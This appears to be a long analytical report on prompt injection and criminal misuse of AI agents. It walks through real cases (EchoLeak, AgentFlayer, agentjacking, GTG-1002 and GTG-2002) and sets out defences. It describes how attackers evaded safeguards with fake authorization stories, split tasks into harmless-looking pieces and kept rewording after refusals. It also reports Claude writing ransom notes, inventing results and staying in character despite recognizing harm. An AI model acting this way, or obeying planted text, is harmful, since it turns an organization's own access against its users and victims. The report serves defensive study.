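The theorem's arithmetic is correct, and its conclusion depends entirely on the assumption that the two observations are identical. It is not specific to language models. A human clerk with the same email and no way to check it would face the same choice, and so would a far more intelligent model.

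The theorem also leaves out how common the two cases are and how much each error costs. Suppose paying a fraudulent request costs a company $1,000 and refusing an honest one costs it $20 in delay and complaints. If one request in 100 is fraudulent, paying them all costs an average of $10 per request, and refusing them all costs $19.80. Paying is cheaper until about 2% of requests are fraudulent. A company could accept that trade-off for small refunds but not for large transfers, especially since always paying would attract more fraud.

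*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves another impossibility result under different assumptions. It concerns wrappers, which are programs that rewrite a prompt before it reaches the model. A wrapper can't make every output safe if it leaves safe prompts unchanged and rewrites similar prompts in similar ways. The proof doesn't cover systems that may reject a prompt, and it doesn't address whether a statement is true. OpenAI reached a similarly pessimistic view without a theorem, writing in December 2025 that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved" (Fortune, 2025).

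### What changes when an agent can check

When the agent looks up the refund approval in a protected record, the result becomes part of z(w). The record contains the approval in w⁺ but not in w⁻, so the observations differ and the theorem no longer applies to that pair. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge this, and also that the theorem doesn't prove that indistinguishable pairs exist in every deployment. They still expect such pairs to become more common as agents gain autonomy, because each verification method covers only some of the claims an attacker could invent.

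But a system only has to verify the claims on which a harmful action depends. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) tested browser agents that read a page with a planted note and then tried to give an outsider access to the user's account. The online service accepted a request only if it matched what the user's task had named before the agent started. The agents were still deceived and sent the attacker's request in all 70 attack runs, but the service rejected every one. When the user's task had named the action, it always went through.

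A check has to verify the fact that is in doubt. In Louck and colleagues' tests, a valid digital signature on the misleading package description barely helped, and the attack still succeeded in 69 of 72 cases. The signature proved who had published the package, but the publisher's identity was not in doubt. Boots likewise found that showing an agent where a report came from raised the rate of unauthorized requests from 47.5% to 76.25%. Results from trusted checks, together with information about what the user had permitted, lowered the rate to 15%. A permission check outside the model then blocked every unauthorized request that remained, and the agent completed all 80 legitimate tasks.

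For the refund, the agent therefore needs proof that the department head approved this payment, not just proof of who sent the email. To provide that proof, *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes that a human approver sign a statement listing which actions an agent may take, which need fresh approval and when the permission expires. The approver would also sign each specific request for an action that needs fresh approval.

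Louck and colleagues propose checking whether a speaker has standing to make a claim, rather than whether the claim is true. A speaker has standing if his identity entitles him to make claims about that subject. For example, a publisher may describe his own package but has no standing to announce that a rival's is discontinued. The check was used to decide which package descriptions needed action. It stopped 130 of 131 attacks that had succeeded without it and changed none of 348 honest choices.

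By the same reasoning, a traveller has no authority to confirm that the department head approved his refund. The agent can disregard his statement, true or false, and wait for the department head's own record of the approval. Under the theorem, this would count as blocking a proper action, but an honest traveller only waits longer for his money. When someone with the authority to confirm a claim can do so easily, most of the supposed impossibility is only a delay.

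The trade-off is harder to avoid when the user's request leaves the details open. *ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay his latest electricity bill. The agent must take the amount and the account from the bill, so a service can't compare them with anything the user specified. The paper's defence checks whether trustworthy evidence supports each action. In tests built around such tasks, it reduced the attack success rate from 28.8% to 3.8%, and the agent still completed 87.5% of tasks when there was no attack. Some attacks still succeeded and some legitimate tasks still failed, as the argument would suggest, but both error rates were far below one half.

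Checking whether a source is entitled to make a claim doesn't help against a publisher who lies about his own package, since he is entitled to describe it. An agent also can't look up whether an important client is really about to leave, and someone may have deceived the department head into approving the refund. For fraud against people, *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) recommends confirming a request through an already known contact and, for large sums, having two people verify it independently. An agent could follow the same rules, but it would have to stop and wait for people. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's claim of an unavoidable trade-off is about agents that act without people.

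## How intruders deceived the models they were using themselves

An agent that receives a false refund approval by email can compare it with the instructions of an honest user. But an intruder who operates the model himself is the user and writes most of the context, so the model can check his story only against his later requests and whatever it finds on the networks he sends it to. In several published cases, the story was a pretext, a false account of who is asking and why. The most familiar pretext is that the intruder is a security tester working with the target's permission.

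### A cover story in an instruction file

Anthropic uses the name GTG-2002 for the extortion campaign that brought the term "vibe hacking" into the news. GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, the company's label for people it has caught abusing AI. The operator used Claude Code in attacks that potentially affected at least 17 organizations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

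Claude Code can load a file of standing instructions about how its user likes to work. Anthropic found that this operator had used the file to store his cover story that he was testing network security under official support contracts. The file also described his methods and how he ranked potential victims. It was part of the context in every interaction, so he didn't have to repeat the story.

He threatened to publish what he had stolen instead of encrypting his victims' files as ransomware does. Claude Code analysed the stolen financial records to work out how much to demand, and it wrote the ransom notes. Anthropic gives the demands as $75,000 to $500,000 in one passage and says in another that they occasionally exceeded $500,000. It did not report whether anyone paid.

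The cover story explains only part of what Claude did. Security testers under contract do break into networks and collect passwords, so that work fitted the story. Claude had no way to check a contract and could hardly have avoided being deceived at that stage. But testers don't send their clients ransom notes, so by the time Claude was writing threats, its context contained plain evidence that the story was false.

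### Work divided into harmless-looking pieces

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation that it called GTG-1002 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) lists about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

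The operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms and to be doing defensive testing. In a web summary with the same title, Anthropic instead says they told Claude that it was an employee of such a firm. The operators had also built software that divided each attack into small technical tasks and passed them to separate instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate in isolation, and the instance that received it couldn't see the wider purpose.

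Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the move from exploring a network to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords, and the final selection of data to take. In one typical sequence, the agent worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

Anthropic inferred that percentage from the pace, volume and pattern of requests, and didn't explain what it counted as a unit of work. The figure also seems to leave out building the attack software. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that humans did this part and that it was the hardest. He thought the whole operation would have taken a team of about ten without AI. A day after publication, Anthropic also corrected the peak speed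 in its web summary from thousands of requests per second to thousands in total, often several per second.

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported login credentials that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts as it found them and notified affected organizations, but the group had already stolen data.

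### Why the pretexts worked

Legitimate security testers ask models for much the same help as intruders do. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, the security company's study of AI session logs, describes a case that appears legitimate. A researcher was taking part in a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report security flaws. He had written an instruction file listing the systems he was allowed to test, those that were off limits and the payment for each class of flaw. The model helped without objection.

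That file and the one in GTG-2002 gave the model the same kind of evidence, a user's unverified statement that the work was authorized. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem therefore applies, and a model that helps the tester also helps the intruder. The tester and the intruder can even be the same person. In 2026 Anthropic described an extortionist who claimed to have collected genuine bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies he had broken into.

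Splitting the work deceives a model in another way, by withholding evidence. A short calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a monitor has to decide whether a series of requests, r₁ to rₙ, comes from an intruder or a tester. If the requests are independent once we know who is asking, the odds that he is an intruder are

odds after n requests = initial odds × ∏ᵢ P(rᵢ | intruder) / P(rᵢ | tester)

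Suppose one user in 1,000 is an intruder, and an intruder is twice as likely as a tester to make each request. After one request, the probability that the user is an intruder rises from 0.1% to 0.2%. After ten, it is about 51%. The probability stays at 0.2% for a monitor that assesses each request separately, or for a model that receives only one of the ten.

Real requests are not independent, so examining them together helps less than it would if they were. It doesn't help at all if testers make the same requests as often as intruders, because the ratio of the two rates is then 1. Testers explore networks about as often as intruders do, but they write ransom notes far less often. Examining a whole session therefore helps against tasks split into smaller requests, but it won't expose an intruder who has so far done only what a tester would do.

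### Doubts about the espionage case

Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 drew criticism within days, mostly for what it left out. Investigators normally publish indicators of compromise, technical traces such as the addresses of an attacker's computers, so that other organizations can search for them. Anthropic published none. Murray (2025) pointed out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that defenders therefore couldn't tell whether the same group had attacked them. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont made the same complaint and added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that existing products can detect them. Klein answered that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with companies and laboratories that have agreements to receive them (CyberScoop). Private sharing helps those organizations but doesn't let independent researchers check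 Anthropic's account.

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the case but wanted to know which tasks AI had sped up compared with ordinary tools, how often people had to step in and where the model had made things up. Anthropic answered only in part, comparing hours of machine work with minutes of human work but giving no count of failures and no transcripts. Murray suspected that invented results might explain why so few of the 30 attacks succeeded. This is plausible, though nobody knows how a purely human team would have done against the same targets.

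Other objections concerned motives. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would choose a closely monitored American model, and guessed that it wanted to be noticed. Anthropic has since described a Russian espionage group that used Claude throughout its operations, so the choice may be less odd. According to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun accused Anthropic of frightening people with "dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated away. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to ask for outside evidence, but it doesn't make the account false. Anthropic had access to the conversations, so it is well placed to know what the operators told Claude and that Claude complied, but its evidence of how far AI changed the outcome is much weaker.

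### What attackers' own logs show

Some outside evidence comes from intruders who were careless with their records. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes how the malware researchers OALABS analyzed more than 1,000 Claude Code and Codex sessions. An amateur had copied the agents onto a server he had broken into. The server's owner found them and gave OALABS the whole folder, including the prompts and the models' reasoning. The sessions documented breaches of at least 14 companies.

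The intruder gave vague instructions and left Claude to work out the details. When an agent did not immediately comply, he usually claimed to be doing security research or an authorized red-team exercise, a simulated attack that an organization orders on itself. The logs contained only ten policy blocks, nine from Claude and one from Codex, and he got past most of them by rewording his request. Dividing the ten blocks by the 1,000 sessions would not give the refusal rate for attacks, because not every session involved an attack. He used one session, for example, to have Claude improve his résumé.

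Most of the blocks came when he asked how to make money from the stolen data. Both agents often correctly recognized that this was unlikely to be part of a legitimate exercise. So the safeguards worked best when his requests no longer resembled a tester's, but he still eventually got a list of suggestions that included extortion. The logs contain no evidence that he earned any money.

Cisco Talos studied logs that a range of attackers had accidentally exposed. It found that simple, unverified claims of ownership or permission were often enough to get a model's help, across models and platforms. *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* (Ahmed, 2026) mentions a similar case from earlier in the year, when attackers who said they were hunting a bug bounty stole data from the Mexican government.

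Models did sometimes object. A few asked for a link to the bounty programme or a written description of what the user was allowed to test. One agreed to look for flaws but refused to change anything on a live system. One man already had a working tool for flooding websites with traffic when the model began to object. Another attacker switched to a model without such restrictions.

A simple pretext may be enough, as the case of a bulk-mail operator in the same study shows. The assistant first warned him that his planned messages came close to phishing, because the recipients had never signed up with his company. He replied that they were former users of his site. The assistant then withdrew its objection, although the names of the data files pointed to other companies, and made up an innocent explanation for those names.

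These logs are valuable because they don't depend on a provider's account of its own product. But they come only from intruders who made mistakes, and more careful ones may use models differently.

### Pretexts and refusals in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. This time the company included indicators of compromise for many of the cases, which partly addresses the earlier criticism. The report uses "vibe hacking" to describe how suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters gave Claude a general goal and let it examine the victim's systems and decide how to proceed.

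The chapter on hacking contains little about what the attackers told Claude. The clearest descriptions of pretexts and refusals concern surveillance, weapons and propaganda, where the deception works in much the same way.

| Operation | How the operator presented the work | How Claude responded |
|---|---|---|
| Malware and phishing pages aimed at Iranians (GTG-30006) | Made some requests openly and broke other work into ordinary web-development tasks | Refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but was less consistent when the work was spread over later, smaller sessions |
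| Guidance software for rockets in Yemen (GTG-87001) | Hid the purpose and split the work across sessions | Anthropic's safeguards blocked many requests, but not all |
| Surveillance linked to Chinese security bodies (GTG-14021) | Prompted again after a refusal | Refused to produce a report on potential unrest, then wrote guidance naming ten private citizens as targets |
| Anti-torpedo system in China (GTG-17001) | Posed as a US defence manufacturer | Helped to write a technical proposal of more than 200 pages |
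| Election manipulation in Malaysia (GTG-84005) | Negotiated milder wording after refusals | Identified one document as political defamation, but the operator continued towards the same goal |

The Iranian case is the most informative because the same operator made both open and divided requests. Anthropic didn't say how many requests the "nine out of ten" refusal rate covers, so it may rest on a small sample. In the Malaysian and Chinese cases, the operators often responded to a refusal by negotiating with the model rather than giving up. An operator can keep trying until someone closes his account.

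A network of fake dating apps used Claude to play thousands of invented people in conversations with at least 25,000 users, whom the company had promised real human matches. The system prompt looked like one for an ordinary role-playing product, and no single conversation revealed the deception or the payments. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. Ying and colleagues similarly found that recognizing an injection did not always lead to resisting it.

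None of the hacking cases involved Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models, which have stronger safeguards. That is encouraging, but the finding covers only the misuse that Anthropic detected.

### What a provider's records can and cannot show

A provider can read what an operator told the model, what the model replied and which tool calls it made. The provider can also see when the requests arrived and from which account. This is enough to establish that the operator used a pretext and that the model complied.

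The records are much less reliable about what happened elsewhere. Claude may be wrong when it reports that it has broken into a system, as the operators of GTG-1002 discovered. A transcript therefore doesn't prove an intrusion, and the provider needs confirmation from the victim or some other source. The provider also usually can't see whether a victim paid.

An intruder can also hide behind other customers' accounts. A French-speaking hacktivist, GTG-50029, worked for a month using stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. He mixed his traffic with that of the keys' owners, so to Anthropic the activity appeared to come from honest customers. During that month he attacked 42 organizations linked to European politics and gained internal access to at least 14 (separate from the 14 companies in the OALABS case).

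Each provider sees only how its own models are used. Anthropic thinks its cases probably reflect how attackers use other companies' models too, and Cisco Talos' logs support this. But no provider can observe a model that runs on somebody else's machine. Morris reports in *Chinese Hackers Are Running AI Inside Stolen Networks* that Google found hackers had installed open-source models on cloud networks they had broken into.

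The largest published set of provider records has similar limits. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding points for the threat the user posed, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. Many traditional formulas multiply such factors, so the risk is zero if any one is missing. With addition, a user who has built working malware but has no known victim still gets a substantial score. A high score therefore indicates cause for concern but doesn't predict that an attack will succeed.

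The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. They also included only accounts with enough detail to classify the techniques, which could favour more active users. The study can't show how many intruders Anthropic missed, or how many honest testers it banned by mistake.

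GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100, yet it had used Claude for only 30 distinct techniques. Dozens of medium-risk accounts had used about as many, and several low-risk accounts had used more. The group stood out because of how its software linked the steps together, so a monitor that counts suspicious techniques would have ranked it alongside medium-risk accounts.

### Detecting misuse and verifying testers

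Anthropic's defences work at several levels. The quickest are classifiers, programs that examine each request as it arrives. On its most capable models, Anthropic uses them to block activities such as developing ransomware or stealing data in bulk (Guru and colleagues). A classifier can stop harm before it happens, but one that judges each request on its own has the weakness that GTG-1002 exploited.

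Detection across a session or several accounts can reveal an attack that was split into pieces. After GTG-1002, Anthropic began developing ways to detect autonomous attacks early and to investigate operations spread over many accounts. It is also developing signals for long chains of automated steps. This kind of detection takes time because evidence has to accumulate before a pattern emerges, and the attack continues in the meantime. In some of the 2026 cases, criminals went from first access to large-scale theft within hours.

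When Anthropic identifies an operation, it bans the accounts, but this may not stop the work for long. In May 2026 it shut out a platform that resold its models to researchers in countries Anthropic doesn't serve, and the operator was back within days. Bans are even less effective when attackers use stolen keys, because the banned account belongs to a victim and the thief can switch to another key.

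All of these measures can also catch legitimate testers. Nick Biasini of Cisco Talos says the models are "in a tough spot" because they have to support people who look for security flaws for a living (Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026)). He advises companies not to rely on the models' safeguards at all, and to monitor their own networks for agents.

Safeguards against misuse can also hinder defenders. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test. Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse the logs with Claude, but the safeguards blocked its requests because the logs contained real attack commands. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the team turned to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and used it to reconstruct a timeline of about 17,600 events. Because Hugging Face ran the model itself, the stolen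 credentials in the logs stayed on its own systems. OALABS argues that broader refusals would hurt defenders more than attackers, who can switch to older or less restricted models. Defenders can switch too, as Hugging Face did, but it had to do so during an emergency.

Verified access is meant to reduce this problem. For riskier work that both attackers and defenders do, Anthropic now directs users to its Cyber Verification Program, which lets defensive professionals keep using its models. A provider can then apply strict rules to unverified users without refusing everyone. In terms of the earlier calculation, verification lowers the initial odds that a user is an intruder, so the same requests are less suspicious.

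But proof that someone is a professional tester doesn't prove that a particular company has hired him. Someone who steals a verified account may also get its privileges. A provider would need the owner of the target network to confirm that it has authorized the test, and for which systems and dates. Honest testers usually have such an agreement already, but someone would have to check it before the work began, and urgent jobs like Hugging Face's leave little time for that.

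## How planted text turns an organization's own agents against it

Banning accounts and verifying testers can't stop an attacker who has no account and only plants text for the victim's own agent to read.

### From planted text to stolen data

Most of the published attacks follow the same sequence.

1. The attacker puts text where an agent will read it, such as in an email, a calendar invitation or an error report. Often he needs only an email address or a public web form.
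2. Somebody in the organization gives the agent an ordinary task, and the software adds the planted text to the agent's context.
3. The model takes the text as guidance and produces tool calls that serve the attacker.
4. The software carries out those calls with the access that the organization gave the agent. Data leaves, or a system changes.

The user sets off the attack without knowing it. The attacker can't choose when that happens, but a single planted text can affect everyone whose agent reads it.

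*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer sequence of seven stages, modelled on the ones analysts use for conventional intrusions. The attacker injects the text, jailbreaks the agent, has it explore what it can reach, makes the planted text persist, sends the agent further orders, spreads to other systems and achieves his goal. A conventional intruder studies his target before breaking in, but here the agent does the exploring after it has read the text, so the attacker can start out knowing very little about the organization.

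Brodt and colleagues examined 36 studies and incidents. They report at least 21 attacks that went through four or more stages in their abstract, but at least 15 in their introduction. They acknowledge that attackers can skip stages. The jailbreak is often unnecessary, because an office assistant is meant to search mailboxes and open files, so its safety training gives it no reason to refuse.

### The confused deputy and the lethal trifecta

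Ordinary access controls don't prevent the fourth step, because the agent is the kind of confused deputy that David C described. When an assistant opens a confidential file, the storage system checks whether the assistant may read it, but not whose text prompted the request. The check succeeds because the assistant acts for an employee who may read the file. An outsider who can't open the file can therefore get its contents through the assistant.

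Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, compares the model to a setuid program, a Unix program that runs with its owner's privileges no matter who starts it. Programmers keep such programs small and strict because anyone who starts one can use its privileges for whatever the code allows. A general assistant, by contrast, is useful because it can respond to almost any request.

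Not every confused agent can leak data. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identifies three capabilities that are dangerous in combination:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate with the outside that could carry stolen data

The mailbox assistant described earlier has all three, since it reads private mail, some of that mail comes from strangers, and it can send messages. Removing the sending tool might not be enough. Willison points out that an agent can also leak data by loading an image from a web address that contains the data, or by giving the user such a link to click.

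According to Willison, vendors have usually fixed these flaws by blocking the route by which data could leave. That works for a finished product, but many users now assemble their own agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets agents find and use outside tools and data sources. A user might connect one tool that reads private files and another that reads public web pages, and neither tool's maker would know about the combination. Sometimes a single tool is enough for an attack, as with a GitHub tool Willison describes that could read bug reports from anyone, open private code and publish changes containing that code.

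The trifecta is a test only for data theft. An agent that can't send data out can still be made to delete appointments or alter records if it reads untrusted content and has a tool that can make those changes.

### EchoLeak

The best-documented case is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a vulnerability that Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Teams and other Office programs. Copilot could search an employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats. Only people inside the organization could use it, but anyone could add text to what it searched by emailing an employee.

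Ravia, who led the research group, explains how one email could be enough to steal sensitive details through Copilot. When an employee asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot retrieved the attacker's email along with internal material. The email led Copilot to put sensitive details from its context into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser then loaded the image automatically, which sent the details to the attacker.

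Microsoft had a classifier to catch injections, a filter to remove outside links and a list of approved sites for images. Aim found a gap in each. The classifier missed Aim's email because the email read like a request to its human recipient. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian later measured the same weakness in two other detectors.

Aim called the attack "zero-click" because the victim didn't have to click on a link or open an attachment. The victim did have to use Copilot, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) assumes that he does so at least occasionally in his normal work. The attack could expose only what was in Copilot's context at the time, but that could include the earlier conversation and anything Copilot had just retrieved.

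Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers didn't have to do anything. It published an advisory on June 11. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed the flaw had affected no customers. Reddy and Gujral report only that there was no evidence of real attacks. Their statement is safer, because a search of records can't show much more than that. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

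Reddy and Gujral go too far in calling EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to steal data from a production system. A researcher carried out the attack, and Willison lists 14 earlier cases of the same general kind in commercial products, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023. Ravia makes the narrower and more defensible claim that earlier attacks either required the user to point the chatbot at the malicious material or strictly limited what an attacker could take.

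### AgentFlayer

In August 2025 the security company Zenity demonstrated attacks on several widely used products at the Black Hat conference. Zenity's *AgentFlayer* describes them as full attack chains that needed no interaction from the user. A year earlier, according to SecurityWeek, Zenity had hijacked Microsoft's Copilot with planted emails, Teams messages and calendar invitations. In *Pwn the Enterprise*, a note that accompanied the 2025 talk, the researchers say the situation had since worsened because the assistants had become agents that could act.

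Zenity demonstrated an attack on Salesforce Einstein, an assistant for customer records, by planting text in the records through a form on a company's website. According to The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits*, a salesperson then only had to ask for the latest cases, and the agent replaced the customers' email addresses with addresses at a domain the attacker controlled. No data left the company at that moment, but its staff would have sent the attacker every later message meant for those customers. Salesforce said it had fixed the flaw on July 11, before the talk.

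Another demonstration used ChatGPT's connection to a user's Google Drive. A shared document contained text too small and pale for a person to notice. When the user asked for a summary of a meeting, ChatGPT instead searched the drive for API keys and sent them out.

A third case involved the coding tool Cursor and Jira, a system for tracking tasks. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025) uses it to illustrate the trifecta. The untrusted content came from public support requests, which Jira took in automatically. The private data were credentials on the developer's machine, and the route out was a comment that the public could read, where the agent posted them. The Decoder says this required no user action, but *Agentic AI and Security* describes a developer using the agent to go through Jira tickets. As with EchoLeak, "zero-click" means that the victim did nothing unusual.

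OpenAI and Microsoft released fixes, but some vendors declined, saying their products were working as intended. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Vulnerable to ‘Silent Hijacking,’ Security Researchers Warn* (2025) doesn't name them. These vendors are partly right, because customers buy agents to read records and act on them. But refusing to fix the flaws leaves customers with a risk that the vendors understand much better. Zenity sells protection for agents, so it has an interest in alarming people, but the fixes from OpenAI and Microsoft indicate that at least those flaws were real.

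### Calendar invitations and Gemini

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked Google's Gemini assistant on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant by planting text in emails, shared documents and calendar invitations. Gemini read the text when the user asked about messages or meetings. Across 14 scenarios, the text caused Gemini to delete appointments, leak emails, stream video of the user through Zoom, and open the windows and switch on the boiler in an apartment. The researchers tested only their own accounts.

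They rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high risk or worse. The rating combines the severity of the harm with a likelihood score,

L = (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + f₄ + f₅ + f₆) / 6

Each f is a number from 0 to 3, where 3 is the easiest for the attacker. The six factors are equipment, expertise, opportunity, prior knowledge, preparation time and how much the user has to do. A score of 2.4 or more counts as "very likely".

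The score measures how easy an attack is, not how often anyone tries it. Because it is an average, it can also hide a serious obstacle. An attack that required secret details of how Google built the assistant would get 0 for prior knowledge, but if it got 3 for the other five factors, it would still average 15/6 = 2.5, which counts as "very likely". The demonstrated attacks didn't have this obstacle, because the attacker needed little more than the victim's email address. The exact percentage therefore matters less than the demonstrations.

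Nassi and colleagues reported their attacks to Google in February 2025. Google added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and better injection detection, and the researchers estimated that such measures could lower the risk to between very low and medium. In a statement, Google thanked them but called the techniques "theoretical", although they had recorded the attacks on video against its working products.

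SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* reports that the security company Miggo later found another attack through the calendar. Planted text in an invitation led Gemini to summarize the user's private meetings and put the summary in a new calendar event. SC Media reports that Google confirmed and fixed this flaw too. Because the data left through the calendar itself, a company that had blocked its assistant from sending email or loading outside images would still have had all three parts of the trifecta.

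### Coding agents and fake error reports

A coding agent can usually run commands on its user's computer, so an attacker who misleads it may gain much more than a few documents. In June 2026, Tenet Security described such an attack, which it named agentjacking.

The attack uses Sentry, a service that collects reports of software errors. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) explains that a website using Sentry has to include a public key in its code. Anyone can use this key to send in a report, though not to read anything. Tenet sent fake reports that imitated Sentry's advice on fixing an error. When a developer asked an agent to deal with the open errors, the agent fetched the reports through MCP and ran the recommended code with the developer's privileges.

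According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, this could expose data including keys to cloud services, GitHub access tokens and the addresses of private code repositories. The attacker doesn't need an agent that has a tool for sending data out, because the code can send it.

According to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports*, agents at more than 100 real companies ran Tenet's test code, including one at a Fortune 100 technology firm. Tenet also found 2,388 organizations with exposed keys that would let someone send them a fake report, but an organization is vulnerable only if it also has an agent that reads the reports and can run code. Tenet reported an 85% success rate in its controlled tests, which included Claude Code, Cursor and Codex.

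The agents ran the code even when their system prompts told them to treat tool results as untrusted. The developer had asked for a fix, and the report contained one. Barak Sternberg of Tenet told TechSpective (2026) that an agent treats the fix as the conclusion of its own investigation, so a warning about outside data has no effect. Nobody has measured this inside the models, but it fits the earlier finding that false information can deceive a model without giving it an order.

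Nobody has accepted responsibility for a full fix. Tenet contacted Sentry on June 3. Sentry acknowledged the problem, called it "technically not defensible" and added a filter for one string of text, which wouldn't stop a differently worded report. Sternberg accepts that Sentry can't see what happens in a customer's agent after the data leaves its servers. He adds that a model's developer knows too little about a customer's business to tell a legitimate software installation from a malicious one. The customer is in the best position to act, because it decides which outside material its agents read and whether they can run code without asking. Tenet, which sells agent security, has released a free tool for this.

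### Security agents that attacked their own users

A company can tell its coding agent to ignore public error reports, but an agent that tests security has to read what hostile systems send it. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025) tested what happens when a hostile system attacks the agent testing it. They targeted CAI, an agent framework for security testing from Mayoral-Vilches's own company, Alias Robotics. CAI could run commands on the tester's computer.

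Researchers had an agent built to find and exploit security flaws examine a web server that they controlled. The server's page contained text that presented a command as evidence of a flaw, so the agent prepared to run it. The command would have given the server's owner control of the tester's computer, but the researchers intercepted it before it ran. The attack took less than 20 seconds and didn't require anyone to click anything. In another test, the agent sent its own settings, including an access key, to the server.

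All 14 variants of the attack worked at first, although CAI already labelled the server's replies as data. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning suspect that the label made the text seem more trustworthy, but they infer this from the agent's behaviour and did not test the label's effect separately. The false context worked because it fit the agent's job. A command that takes over a computer would look alarming in a recipe or an invoice, but a security tester sees such commands all the time.

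The researchers then added four layers of defence, which stopped every attack in their tests and raised false alarms less than 0.1% of the time. They already knew the attacks when they designed the defences, so the result is weak evidence that the defences would stop an attacker who adapts to them.

### A forged click in Claude for Chrome

Claude for Chrome is a browser extension that lets Claude act on websites where the user is already logged in. In July 2026, the company Manifold Security reported that another extension could start some tasks in Claude for Chrome by faking a click. The attacker misrepresents what the user wants without planting any text.

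The flaw remained after Anthropic responded to an earlier one. LayerX, a browser-security company, had found that any script running on claude.ai could send the extension arbitrary prompts, because the extension trusted the site without checking which script was sending them. LayerX called this a confused-deputy problem. Anthropic then limited outside requests to nine fixed tasks, three of which read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar. But the extension still didn't check whether a person or a script had clicked to start a task. The Hacker News (2026) confirmed this by examining the extension's code.

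The attack works only if the user has installed a malicious extension with access to claude.ai. By default, the user must also approve the task in a dialogue box, but if they have switched on a mode called "Act without asking", the task runs immediately. Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 with the approval step and 9.6 without it. Manifold showed that a forged click could start a task, but did not demonstrate an attacker collecting someone's mail. Some tasks do more than read data. In one that TechRadar describes, Claude finds promotional emails and clicks their unsubscribe links.

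Manifold reported the problem on May 21. Anthropic closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying flaw, which it said "remains open pending a complete fix". The code was unchanged eight releases later, and there was no patch by July 14. A second finding was that a setting in the address of the extension's own panel could switch off permission checks. Anthropic dismissed this finding because only the extension could change the setting. No one has shown otherwise, but one more bug could remove the approval step.

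Manifold classified the forged click as indirect prompt injection. This stretches the term, because Anthropic wrote the prompts and the flaw was the same whichever Claude model the user had chosen. Even a model that rejected all planted text would have received what looked like a legitimate request. Planted text is also still a problem for browser agents. CTech reports that in August 2026 Zenity demonstrated attacks on five of them, including Claude's, that required no click and could steal information or take over accounts.

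### The cases compared

| Case and finder | What the agent could access | What the user had to do | Known victims | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (Aim Security) | Mail, files, internal sites and chats | Ask Copilot an ordinary question | None | Microsoft fixed it in May 2025 |
| AgentFlayer, Einstein (Zenity) | Customer records, with permission to change them | Ask for the latest cases | None reported | Salesforce fixed it in July 2025 |
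| AgentFlayer, ChatGPT (Zenity) | Files in a connected Google Drive | Ask for a summary | None reported | OpenAI released a fix |
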